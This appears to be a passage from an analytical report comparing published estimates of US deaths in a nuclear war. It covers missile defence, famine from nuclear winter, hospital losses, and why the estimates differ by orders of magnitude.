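Both papers end by calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and Helfand led both, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Their politics do not make the arithmetic wrong, and both papers credit the defence with a success rate that nobody has demonstrated under realistic conditions. But their choice of targets favours their case, because an attacker who wants to kill as many civilians as possible is the hardest test for a partial defence. Neither paper reports how the same defence would perform against an attack on military targets.

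### How much could a defence stop?

Neither physicians' paper predicts an interception rate. The most thorough public assessment of what the technology can do is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a revision of a 2022 study by a group of physicists and engineers chaired by Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois. The group deliberately took an easy case, asking whether the United States could defend itself against a single North Korean missile, or ten in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years.

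They concluded that it probably could not do so reliably. They judged that the capabilities of current systems are "low and will likely remain low", and that engineers have solved few of the main problems. Each stage of a missile's flight poses different problems. The rocket engine burns for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor would have to be close by to reach the missile in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defence longer, but nobody has settled how to deal with the countermeasures an attacker could use. The last stage, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, takes less than a minute, and an interceptor can protect only the area around itself.

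The group did not examine a Russian or Chinese attack but said that defending against one would probably be much harder. It also said that no existing system had been shown to work against a realistic threat from long-range missiles. The 44 interceptors now in place have succeeded in 55 percent of their closely scripted tests, according to the 2026 physicians' report. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the conclusions of the 2022 version.

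The physicists also estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles of an older, slower-burning type from orbit might take 5,500 interceptors and as much as $180 billion. CBO estimated 7,800 satellites for a similar number of missiles. The two used different assumptions, but both found that stopping about ten missiles would take thousands of satellites, because at any moment most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. The physicists estimated that one additional missile would cost about $20 million and that the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to counter it. They accepted that cheaper commercial rockets might cut the cost of the interceptors by a factor of ten or more, which would still leave the attacker with a large cost advantage.

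Lamb and Grego (2026) applied these findings to Trump's programme in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* and saw "no prospect" of a system that could defend against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. The same people, including Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, led the earlier study, so the article adds little independent support for its findings. CBO does provide independent support, because its analysts started from the requirements in Trump's order and still expected a full-scale attack to overwhelm the resulting system.

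Supporters answer that the technology is improving. Henry Obering, a retired air force general who once directed the Missile Defense Agency, argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026) that a comprehensive shield is more achievable now than in the 1980s. Guetlein is counting on lasers and other directed energy, artificial intelligence and faster data processing to lower the cost of each interception. The physicists found wide agreement that lasers able to destroy a long-range missile during launch would not be feasible within the 15 years they considered, which run past Guetlein's date of 2035. Guetlein may intend to use lasers for other purposes, such as shooting down drones or cruise missiles, but that would do little against the attacks behind the large casualty totals.

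Obering also points to the recent war in the Middle East, where he thinks missile defences saved hundreds and perhaps thousands of lives. That is a fair claim about defences against shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads, but it is weak evidence about nuclear attack. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, Lamb and Grego argue that the record of Israeli and American systems in that region does not carry over to intercontinental missiles, which fly much faster. A defence against nuclear attack would also need a higher success rate. Stopping 90 percent of conventional missiles is a very good result, but the physicists estimate that each nuclear warhead that gets through to a large city might kill as many as a million people.

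### The case for a partial defence

Few supporters of missile defence still promise complete protection. They argue instead for a defence that could stop a small attack. *Accidental nuclear war*, a 1998 study cited by Helfand and colleagues and written by some of the same authors, estimated that an accidental or unauthorised launch of 64 warheads from a single Russian submarine could kill about 6.8 million people. A defence that reliably stopped such an attack would be worth having because it would save millions of lives, although nobody seems to have published a calculation of how many.

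Lamb and Grego write that the small attacks supporters have in mind range from one missile fired by accident, with perhaps five to ten warheads, to a coercive strike with about 60 and an unauthorised submarine launch with about 100. They doubt that the existing system could cope with more than a few simple missiles in the next 15 years. CBO was more hopeful that a new system could defend against small attacks, but at a cost of more than a trillion dollars.

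The rest of the case for missile defence is that it could deter attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense* argues that some protection raises the threshold for an attack, because an enemy could no longer be sure that one or two missiles would get through. The enemy would have to launch a larger attack, which would certainly bring a strong American response. The 2022 Missile Defense Review, though far less ambitious than Golden Dome, similarly aimed to deny enemies the ability to carry out small coercive nuclear attacks and to leave their planners unsure of success.

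CBO said a defence might deter small raids but encourage an enemy that had decided to attack to launch a strike large enough to get through. It considered the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how well the enemy believes the system works. McNamara and the generals had the same disagreement, and no new evidence has resolved it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a research group that favours stronger nuclear forces, disputes the claim that defences provoke dangerous reactions and wants "some measure of protection" against China and Russia.

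Some benefits of missile defence are unrelated to nuclear deaths. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy might use long-range conventional weapons to achieve a strategic effect without provoking nuclear retaliation, and that Golden Dome is partly a response to this. JINSA's *The Missing Shield* (2026), a report by a pro-defence institute in Washington, emphasises Iranian missile and drone attacks and quotes Guetlein telling Congress in April 2026 that "the homeland is relatively undefended". A system could be worth building for these reasons even if it barely changed the toll of a large nuclear war.

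The physicists and the supporters also disagree about what counts as protection. Lamb's group wrote that a defence against nuclear missiles "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", since even one warhead on a city would be a catastrophe, while the other side would begin reacting to the defence at once. They recognised that a partial defence might limit the damage in a war, but did not study this. The 2002 averages suggest that if a defence stopped 30 percent of an attack, and the attacker had not changed its plans because of the defence, tens of millions of lives would be saved and 68 million people would still die.

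### Is there an official estimate?

No official estimate of the lives Golden Dome would save appears to be public. The 2022 review said that defences should help protect the population if deterrence failed, but did not quantify this. CBO estimated the cost of its notional system and the size of attack it could engage, but the summary of its report gives no figure for deaths with or without the system.

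Outsiders could not easily fill the gap, because the Pentagon has not released the design. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. Guetlein accepts that the public knows little about the programme and says this is for security reasons. An analyst would need to know the number of interceptors, their locations and how often they hit. Even for CBO's hypothetical system, only the number is available.

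McNamara's staff gave President Johnson estimates of American deaths with and without each version of Nike-X, and the government later declassified them. The Pentagon may have made similar calculations for Golden Dome in secret. If so, they will probably stay classified for a long time, as most official estimates made since the 1980s have.

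## Which deaths do the totals leave out?

Most of the totals, including the Pentagon's missile defence estimates of the 1960s and the physicians' estimates of 2002 and 2026, leave out indirect deaths, such as those from disease, cold or hunger in the months and years after an attack. Some climate scientists now think that hunger would kill more than ten times as many people worldwide as the explosions.

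### Untreated injuries and lost hospitals

An estimate that ran past the first month would have to start with the injured, who number 9 million in the 2,000-warhead attack that Helfand and colleagues modelled in 2002. To find out how much medical care would remain, the physicians compared their fire zones with the locations of 5,939 American hospitals and counted everything inside a zone as destroyed. They did the same for their 500-warhead attack on cities, with a defence stopping 20 percent of the warheads:

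| | Total before the attack | Share lost, 2,000 warheads | Share lost, 500 warheads on cities, 20 percent intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5,939 | 16.4 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Beds | 1,000,617 | 24.4 percent | 35.5 percent |
| Intensive care beds | 85,521 | 28.2 percent | 41.5 percent |
| Burn beds | 1,151 | 44.8 percent | 50.8 percent |
| Operating rooms | 23,233 | 25.4 percent | 36.6 percent |

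The share of beds lost is higher than the share of hospitals lost, presumably because the biggest hospitals are in the biggest cities. Nuclear explosions cause many severe burns, and the country had only 1,151 beds for burn patients to begin with. In the Phoenix area, the attack on cities would leave six hospitals with 531 beds for 177,000 injured people.

The table probably understates the loss of care, because it counts a hospital just outside a fire zone as intact. That hospital might have no electricity, since the 2,000-warhead attack could knock out up to 68 percent of American generating capacity. It might also run out of supplies. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists working on disarmament, notes in *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) that hospitals depend on international networks for drugs, vaccines and equipment, and that a nuclear war could disrupt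 these networks for several years.

### Disease, exposure and cancer

Helfand and colleagues left out later deaths because they are harder to calculate than direct ones. Some people would die of exposure, some would starve because food could not reach them, and others would die in epidemics as sanitation broke down and radiation weakened people's immune systems. The estimate also leaves out cancers, damage to ecosystems and contamination from wrecked nuclear power stations. Citing earlier work that included WHO's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), Helfand and colleagues wrote that later deaths might exceed the direct ones.

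Failures in one system make failures in others worse. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, October 2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance are tightly linked and that their operators have built them for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and bring down water and power systems, just when governments were least able to respond. If Ritchie is right, the 1976 Oak Ridge study was too optimistic in assuming that a working federal government would get grain to the survivors.

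Cancer deaths are easier to calculate because their number depends on the radiation dose. The Princeton group, for example, estimated one to eight million.

Damage to the ozone layer would have a much smaller effect. Smoke high in the atmosphere would heat the air there and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the following century. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would lead to up to 17,000 fewer deaths, because the smoke would be thick enough to block the ultraviolet light for the first several years. Neither figure is for the United States alone, and both assume that people spend as much time outdoors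 as they did before the war.

### How smoke could cause a famine

The largest published estimates of indirect deaths come from research on climate. In a 1958 memo about a nuclear war exercise, national security adviser Robert Cutler told President Eisenhower that nobody knew what such a war would do to the weather or to crops (quoted in Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). Scientists then mostly studied fallout, dust and the ozone layer until the early 1980s, when Soviet and American researchers found that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cause what they called a nuclear winter.

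Heat from large fires carries soot upward. Rain and settling remove it fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, the dry layer above most weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which lifts them higher, and winds spread them around the world. The ground below gets less sunlight, cools and receives less rain. Cooling would begin within weeks and be at its worst two to three years after the war, according to a review of the research, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Researchers have observed smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rise into the stratosphere and stay there for many months. Those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, compared with 5 million tonnes in the smallest war that the modellers consider.

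Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University, with eight colleagues, published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine in 2022. They put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and would eat their stored food in the first year. For the second year, they worked out how many people each country could feed at 1,911 calories a day, a minimum for survival, and counted everyone else as having no food. The figures below assume that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. All of them are for the whole world:

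| Soot | War | Direct deaths worldwide | People worldwide without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
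| 150 million tonnes | The United States, its allies, Russia and China | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The estimates from 0.26 to 5.3 billion are for different wars, and only the last row involves an attack on the United States. Robock, Xia and Mian now estimate about 6 billion famine deaths for that war. The increase is probably due mostly to population growth, because the 2022 study used the world population of 2010.

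The 2022 study calculates the number of people without food from the pre-war population, so its figure includes some who would already have died in the explosions. Adding the last two columns together would count them twice.

### The result for the United States

The study also estimated how much food each country would have in the second year. For the United States, the change from the 2010 level was:

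| Soot | Farmers feed livestock as before | People eat half of the livestock feed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 11 percent less | 71 percent more |
| 16 million tonnes | 46 percent less | About the same |
| 27 million tonnes | 62 percent less | 33 percent less |
| 37 million tonnes | 76 percent less | 60 percent less |
| 47 million tonnes | 86 percent less | 79 percent less |
| 150 million tonnes | 99 percent less | 99 percent less |

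The United States feeds so much maize and soya to animals that its people could get through a small loss of sunlight by eating the feed themselves. The feed would stop being enough somewhere between 16 and 47 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. At 150 million tonnes, almost nothing would grow, and eliminating food waste would barely help.

These figures cover only the effects of the smoke. The researchers expected local problems, such as wrecked infrastructure, contamination and broken supply chains, to matter more in the countries at war. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, so an American harvest after an attack could be worse than the table shows.

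Other omissions make the estimates too high. The study assumes that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and it leaves out foods that need little light, such as mushrooms or protein grown from bacteria. The researchers thought such changes would be hard to make by the second year. Fewer survivors would also need less food, though there would be fewer people to grow it. Robock, Xia and Mian say that current models probably underestimate the harm. That is plausible for a country under attack, but harder to defend for the rest of the world, where adaptation might help more. Xia acknowledged in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* that the study depends on many assumptions and simplifications about how the food system would respond.

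The most important assumption is the size of the war. The 150 million tonnes of soot come from 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, all exploding on urban targets. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads and a mix of urban and other targets. The Academies' committee thought countries would probably use about half of their stockpiles, and noted that some earlier studies had assumed all of them. It also said that the number of explosions could be considerably higher or lower than 2,000. The figure of 5.3 billion is for a war with more than twice as many weapons as the committee's suggested baseline, and a larger share of them aimed at cities. A smaller war could still cause famine, because in the model only 500 weapons on South Asian cities produced 47 million tonnes of soot, enough to cut American food by about four-fifths.

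### How much smoke would reach the stratosphere?

Congress ordered the National Academies' review in 2021 (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The committee assessed how well scientists understand each step from the explosions to the effects on society. It did no modelling of its own and left out fallout, so its report contains no death toll.

The committee judged that modellers can simulate the climate relatively well, but that the steps before and after the climate response are less certain. Modellers first need to know how much fuel cities contain, and the data are much poorer than for forests. They also need to know how much soot each tonne of burning material gives off, which is highly uncertain, and to predict how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out on the way. The committee called the removal of particles by rain "a major unknown". After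 the climate responds, the outcome depends on farmers, markets and governments. These uncertainties accumulate, and the committee concluded that nobody can give precise outcomes for any particular war. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

Robock, Xia and Mian stress that the National Academies report confirms the basic idea from the 1980s that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that speakers at the launch urged researchers to pay less attention to the worst cases and more to the whole range of what might happen. The two accounts are compatible because the committee accepted the mechanism but thought the amount of smoke was uncertain.

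The main scientific challenge to predictions of large climate effects came from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2018 its researchers predicted that a war between India and Pakistan would have only modest, regional effects on the climate, while other groups predicted years of global cooling from the same war. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of the debate, traces the difference mainly to assumptions about how the fires behave and how high the smoke rises. Robock, Xia and Mian reply that several climate modelling groups have found similar results for similar amounts of smoke. That is good evidence about what smoke would do in the stratosphere, but those groups start with the smoke already there, and the Los Alamos team doubted that so much would reach it. The disagreement is unsettled, and it is closely related to the dispute over firestorms and direct deaths,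 because fires less fierce than Postol expected would kill fewer people and send up less smoke.

### Research in 2026

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who co-wrote the 2022 famine study, gave Stanford University's Drell Lecture on 13 October 2026. According to the lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people worldwide, about ten times as many as fallout. He thinks environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, approaching the population of the planet. Toon described deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to compute and environmental deaths as difficult. He proposed ways to reduce the uncertainty, including using satellite measurements of buildings to estimate fuel and measuring smoke from burning buildings. No such smoke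 measurements exist yet.

No federal agency has set up a research programme, according to Toon. Robock, Xia and Mian add that official American models still leave these deaths out. They quote a 2024 National Academies report on the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that estimates the consequences of nuclear explosions. The report found that the agency concentrates on prompt effects and military objectives and so gives only a "partial accounting". Some strategists have worried that too much attention to humanitarian effects would weaken deterrence, because enemies might conclude that the United States would not use its weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) raised the opposite concern, that studies of wars too small to cause a nuclear winter might make nuclear weapons more likely to be used.

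On 3 November 2026 Pugwash published *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers that grew out of its June workshop in Stockholm, which concentrated on the Nordic countries. In some models presented there, staple crops in the far north failed almost completely for up to five years after a major war. Sea ice could also close ports that are now open all year, and one suggestion was that governments invest in more icebreakers.

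The most authoritative new assessment should come from the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 experts, with Philippe now serving as its scientific secretary. The panel is studying the effects of nuclear war, from climate to public health, over periods from days to decades. It will report in 2027, according to the web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It first met in September 2025, consulted governments and campaign groups in New York in April 2026, and had scheduled a Geneva session for September. The previous UN study, finished in 1988, concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the global environment, above all if it struck northern cities in summer (United Nations, *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*, 1989).

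Some of the panel's members already have firm views. Deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, said after the first meeting that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025)). Even the worst case in the 2022 study falls short of extinction, since Australia could still feed much of its population.

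### What shelter and missile defence could change

No published study appears to estimate how shelter or missile defence would change the number of indirect deaths. Existing work suggests that shelter would reduce the cancers and infections that follow from fallout, because both depend on the dose. It would do little to prevent hunger, because the public shelters of the 1960s held about two weeks' food and the 2022 study expects the worst shortages to begin in the second year. People saved by shelters would also need food from the same stocks, although some of them could farm, drive or nurse. Stored food, or a way of producing food without much sunlight, would reduce hunger more than stronger shelters would.

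A missile defence that kept warheads from exploding over American cities would save hospitals, power stations and food warehouses as well as people. It is unclear how many hospitals it would save, because Helfand and colleagues published no hospital losses for the attack on cities without a defence. They estimated that the same attack, with a fifth of the warheads intercepted, would still destroy more than a third of the country's hospital beds.

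Missile defence would also reduce the smoke from American cities. But in the largest famine scenario, cities also burn in Russia, China, Japan and western Europe, and their smoke would spread over the United States even if its defences stopped every warhead. Those defences could not prevent the fires that American weapons started abroad. In the 2022 study, a war in South Asia that produces 27 million tonnes of soot cuts the American food supply by between a third and three-fifths, with no attack on the United States.

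## Why do published estimates differ by orders of magnitude?

Published estimates of direct deaths in the United States range from a few hundred thousand to about 165 million, not counting deaths from hunger or disease. Most of the gap comes from the different attacks that analysts assumed, and much of the rest from how well they thought people would shelter. Disputes about physics, including the long argument over fire, explain less.

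### The main estimates side by side

The table below gives each figure as the original source or a later summary published it. The population is the count at the last census before the estimate, except in the 1958 row, which uses the staff's own figure. "None" under defence means the analysts did not include any defence, and a dash means not specified. The 2019 row comes from Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result*, in which Luisa Rodriguez tried to update older estimates.

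| Estimate | Attack | Casualty model | Shelter | Defence | Cut-off | US population | US deaths | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 1974 | All 1,054 missile silos | Mostly fallout | 60 percent in the best local shelter, the rest at a factor of 3 | None | – | 203 million | 800,000 | Fallout |
| Defense Department, 1975 | The same silos | Overpressure; LD50 of 450 rads | Factors a quarter lower than in 1974 | None | Before cancers | 203 million | 5.6 million | Fallout |
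| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | Nuclear forces and command posts, almost 3,000 warheads | Overpressure and conflagration; LD50 of 250 to 450 rads | Half at a factor of 3, half at 10 | None | Includes cancers | 227 million | 13–34 million | Fallout |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Nuclear forces, at most 1,244 warheads | Scaled down from the 1986 row | As in 1986 | None | As in 1986 | 309 million | 4.9–13 million | This one |
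| Philippe, 2023 | 450 silos | Fallout only; LD50 of 400 rads | Ordinary buildings for at least four days | None | Four days' dose | 331 million | 340,000–4.6 million | Fallout |
| National Security Council staff, 1958 | 553 weapons, 2,186 megatons | Blast, heat, radiation and fallout | No national programme | Air defences stop about 61 percent of the bombers within radar cover | One year | 179 million | 50 million | Secret estimates |
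| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1962 | Military and urban-industrial targets | – | About 80 percent improvise fallout protection | – | – | 179 million | 75 million | Secret estimates |
| McNamara, 1966 | Soviet first strike in 1976 | Blast and fallout | More fallout shelters if Nike-X is built | None, or the smaller Nike-X | – | 179 million | 100 million without Nike-X; with it, 15 million, or 90 million if the Soviet Union responds | Cold War missile defence |
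| Defense Department, 1977 | Military and economic targets, all ground bursts | Overpressure and fallout | None, near home, or evacuation | None | 30 days | 203 million | 155–165, 110–145 or 40–55 million | Shelter; evacuation |
| Civil defence agency, 1978 | Similar, half ground bursts | Overpressure and fallout | None, near home, or evacuation | None | 30 days | 203 million | 122, 100 or 20 million | Shelter; evacuation |
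| Helfand and colleagues, 2002 | 2,000 warheads, mostly at silos | Conflagration | Barely affects the total | None; a quarter of warheads fail | Two days' fallout dose | 281 million | 52 million | Shelter |
| Postol, 1986 | 100 one-megaton air bursts over cities | Overpressure, or conflagration | – | None | Direct deaths | 227 million | 14–15 or 36–56 million | Fire |
| Helfand and colleagues, 2002 | 500 warheads on cities | Conflagration | Makes no difference | None, or 30 percent intercepted | Direct deaths | 281 million | 97 or 68 million | Recent missile defence |

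### Which differences matter most

The kind of attack matters most. Schlesinger's two figures of September 1974, about 800,000 deaths for the silos and 95 to 100 million for an all-out attack, came from the same department at the same time, so the choice of targets accounts for most of a hundredfold difference. The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar pattern when it sorted the executive-branch studies of the 1970s by target. These are its ranges, as shares of the national population killed:

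| What the attack hits | People stay where they are | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Under 1 to 11 percent | 5–7 percent |
| Nuclear forces and other military targets | 14–27 percent | 18–25 percent |
| All of these and economic targets | 35–77 percent | 10–43 percent |
| All of these and the population itself | 60–88 percent | 28–51 percent |

The first three ranges in the middle column, each for a different kind of attack, do not overlap, even though the agencies disagreed about shelter, the size of the weapons, the share of ground bursts and the readiness of Soviet forces. The ranges in the evacuation column are less orderly because fewer studies covered evacuation. The arms control agency alone supplied the 18 to 25 percent in the second row. It assumed that only cities of more than 25,000 people would be evacuated and that many of the people outside them would find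 poor shelter. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this estimate was probably too high.

Daugherty and colleagues, working outside the government, argued that as an attack on nuclear forces becomes more comprehensive, the difference in casualties between it and an attack on the population becomes "increasingly blurred", because so many bases and command posts are near cities. The number of weapons doesn't reliably predict the number of deaths either. The physicians estimated many more deaths from 500 warheads than from 2,000 because they assumed different targets for the two attacks.

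The second reason estimates differ is that they assume different levels of protection. In the studies of attacks on nuclear forces, the toll was 22 million if everyone had a protection factor of 3 and 2 million if everyone had at least 25. For an all-out attack after an evacuation, the arms control agency estimated that 32 percent of the population would die if two-thirds of the people outside the cities found fallout shelter, and 43 percent if one-third did. Analysts had little evidence for choosing between those shares.

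Assumptions about fallout are the third most important reason the estimates differ, though for an attack on silos alone they can matter as much as shelter. Philippe's range in the table comes entirely from the weather. The 1962 Pentagon table gave 56 million deaths for an attack on military targets with ground bursts, and 25 million if the Soviet Union used air bursts against unprotected targets. Wind affects the death toll less in a wider attack. Daugherty and colleagues found that the winds that caused the most deaths downwind of the silos tended to cause the fewest around the other targets, so some of the variation cancelled out.

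Missile defence ranks fourth among the reasons estimates differ, mainly because most analysts left it out. McNamara's totals with and without Nike-X show how much it can change an estimate. His third total shows how much of that change depends on how the attacker responds, which is an assumption about the attack.

The choice of fire model ranks fifth among the reasons estimates differ. Postol's two totals for the same 100 explosions differ by a factor of up to about four. But the choice hardly matters for the largest attacks, so it cannot explain why one all-out estimate is 50 million and another 165 million.

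The date at which analysts stop counting deaths explains the least of the disagreement in the table, because nearly all of them stopped early. It can still change an estimate greatly. The 1958 staff estimated 12 million deaths immediately after their attack and 50 million a year later, a larger proportional change than the fire model usually produces. Stopping early may also be the largest source of error, because it leaves out the famine that some climate studies predict. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) similarly suggests that nuclear winter might kill more people worldwide than blast, radiation and fallout, but treats both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain.

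This ranking is a judgement, because few pairs of estimates differ in only one respect. The safest comparisons are between figures that one team calculated with the same method, such as McNamara's or Postol's. Population growth also makes estimates from different decades harder to compare.

### Studies of the uncertainty

Some studies also examine the uncertainty directly, including B. Bennett's *Fatality uncertainties in limited nuclear war* (1977), a RAND report to the Air Force. It came two years after the Pentagon multiplied its estimate for an attack on the silos by seven. Daugherty and colleagues cited Bennett's report when they built their own model.

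Rodriguez used a tool called Guesstimate to calculate with ranges of values instead of single numbers. She drew the ranges from published studies, expert surveys and the predictions of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. She estimated that a war between Russia and NATO would directly kill 51 million people on both sides combined, with a 90 percent chance that the total would lie between 30 and 75 million.

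She estimated American deaths from an attack on nuclear forces by taking the 13 to 34 million that Daugherty and colleagues had estimated in 1986 and reducing it in proportion to the number of warheads Russia could now use. She got 4.9 to 13 million, with an average of 8.7 million. She acknowledged that this would be too high because the Soviet weapons were more powerful. She also made no allowance for population growth, which would make it too low. It is doubtful that deaths fall in proportion to warheads, since many of the deaths in the 1986 study came from a minority of targets near cities.

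The larger uncertainty in her model is whether Russia would attack cities. She put the chance at between 7 and 83 percent and expected about 48 million American deaths if it did. She multiplied the two to get an average of between 3.4 and 40 million deaths. This average is useful for comparing nuclear war with other risks, but it doesn't describe any particular war, because in her model the 48 million deaths occur only if Russia attacks cities.

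Some of her ranges are also too narrow. She gave a 90 percent interval of 48 to 49 million for the deaths from an attack on cities, but thought such an attack might involve from 3 to 950 weapons. Apparently she put the average number of weapons into the formula for deaths, which left out the uncertainty about the size of the attack. When she assumed that both countries would attack only cities and that the war would be more likely to escalate, the total for both sides rose from 51 million to 88 million.

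Forecasters and scientists also disagreed about escalation. In a 2018 survey, superforecasters gave an 84 percent chance that a nuclear attack by a government in the next few years would involve fewer than ten explosions. Climate scientist Alan Robock thought it unlikely that two countries with huge arsenals would stop after a few explosions. Better models of blast or fallout would not settle this disagreement.

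Rodriguez listed 31 simplifying assumptions, scored each for the direction and size of the error it might cause, and added up the scores. The total was 1, on a scale where 93 would mean an enormous overestimate. She read this as a sign of a slight underestimate, although a positive score meant the opposite on her own scale, but the mistake hardly matters with a total so close to zero. More seriously, adding the scores assumes that the errors would cancel out, when her assumptions about escalation alone could change the estimate by tens of millions of deaths.

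*The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) concludes that uncertainty about the scenario can "easily overwhelm" uncertainty about the physical effects. This general conclusion fits the comparison of published totals. The paper advises analysts to choose a scenario openly and vary each choice to see how much the answer changes.

Frankel and colleagues also explain why fire has been hard to include. For years the military tried to build a tool that could predict fire damage reliably enough for planning attacks, and judged every attempt a failure. A planner wants to know whether a particular building will burn, but someone estimating deaths across a country needs only a reasonable average, and Frankel and colleagues thought existing knowledge might be good enough for that. If they are right, the military's reasons for leaving fire out of its damage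 calculations did not justify leaving it out of estimates of deaths.

Indirect effects are much harder to estimate. Frankel and colleagues describe two studies of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. The University of Virginia and Sandia National Laboratories each calculated the economic effects from the same starting conditions. Their estimates differed by a factor of ten, and nobody found a clear explanation.

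*A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) sets out what a complete estimate would have to cover. Its five branches are heat, blast, ionising radiation, electromagnetic pulse and human perceptions, which are linked to each other and to other dangers such as pandemics and global warming. The totals in the table cover at most the first three branches. Rodriguez started from this model but limited her estimate to the direct effects, leaving famine for a separate calculation.

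Congress asked a National Academies committee to examine how analysts assess nuclear risks. The committee's report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), makes no estimate of its own. The committee noted that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Chernobyl can inform estimates for small and medium-sized events, but no past event can do so for a large nuclear war. It called the lack of attention since 1986 to social and psychological effects "noteworthy and disturbing".

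The National Academies committee also warned that experts' opinions are often the only evidence available, and that users need to know where those opinions came from and how they might be biased. Much of the range in Rodriguez's model, for example, comes from her own judgement about escalation. The committee advised analysts to state their assumptions and show how each affects the result. It thought comparisons between options might be more useful to decision makers than absolute figures. The Office of Technology Assessment gave much the same advice in 1979, when it decided against a more detailed study because the result would reveal "more about the assumptions used than about the impact of nuclear war".

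### Did the assumptions follow the argument?

Almost every estimate in the table was used to argue for a policy. Schlesinger wanted more options for limited nuclear war, the civil defence agency wanted money for shelters and evacuation, McNamara wanted to stop Nike-X, the Princeton group wanted to discourage attacks on nuclear forces, and the physicians want to abolish nuclear weapons.

An estimate can legitimately be made to support an argument. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, suggests that quantitative estimates should arguably be central to decisions about disarmament and about keeping missiles ready to launch, because those decisions trade one risk against another. For years, critics complained that officials paid too little attention to deaths. Duffield and von Hippel (1984), in *The Short-Term Consequences of Nuclear War for Civilians*, wrote that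 the debate kept returning to the usefulness of attacks on military targets and gave much less attention to the civilians they would kill.

The assumptions often favoured the analysts' own argument. Schlesinger's analysts assumed good shelter and a restrained attack, which lowered the estimated death toll of a war he wanted people to regard as limited. The Princeton group opposed such a war, and most of its changes to the Pentagon's assumptions raised the estimate. Daugherty and colleagues said they hoped their results would make leaders less likely to seek weapons for attacking the other side's forces.

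The agencies that compared evacuation plans show the same tendency. The Defense Department, whose civil defence agency ran the evacuation programme, estimated that an all-out attack after an evacuation would kill 10 to 26 percent of the population. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was sceptical of civil defence, estimated 32 to 43 percent. It assumed a less thorough evacuation, worse shelter and a somewhat larger attack.

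But some estimates went against their authors' interests. In 1975 the Defense Department told the Senate that an attack on the silos would kill seven times as many people as it had first estimated, which badly weakened Schlesinger's case. The physicians lowered their own total through their assumptions about fallout and faulty warheads, and the Princeton group lowered its total by leaving out the airfields that bombers would use in a crisis.

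Bias was strongest in assumptions about what governments and ordinary people would do, which were hard to disprove. The physics left less room for it. The Princeton group and the Pentagon disagreed about policy, but their totals for an attack on the silos alone were close once they used similar assumptions.

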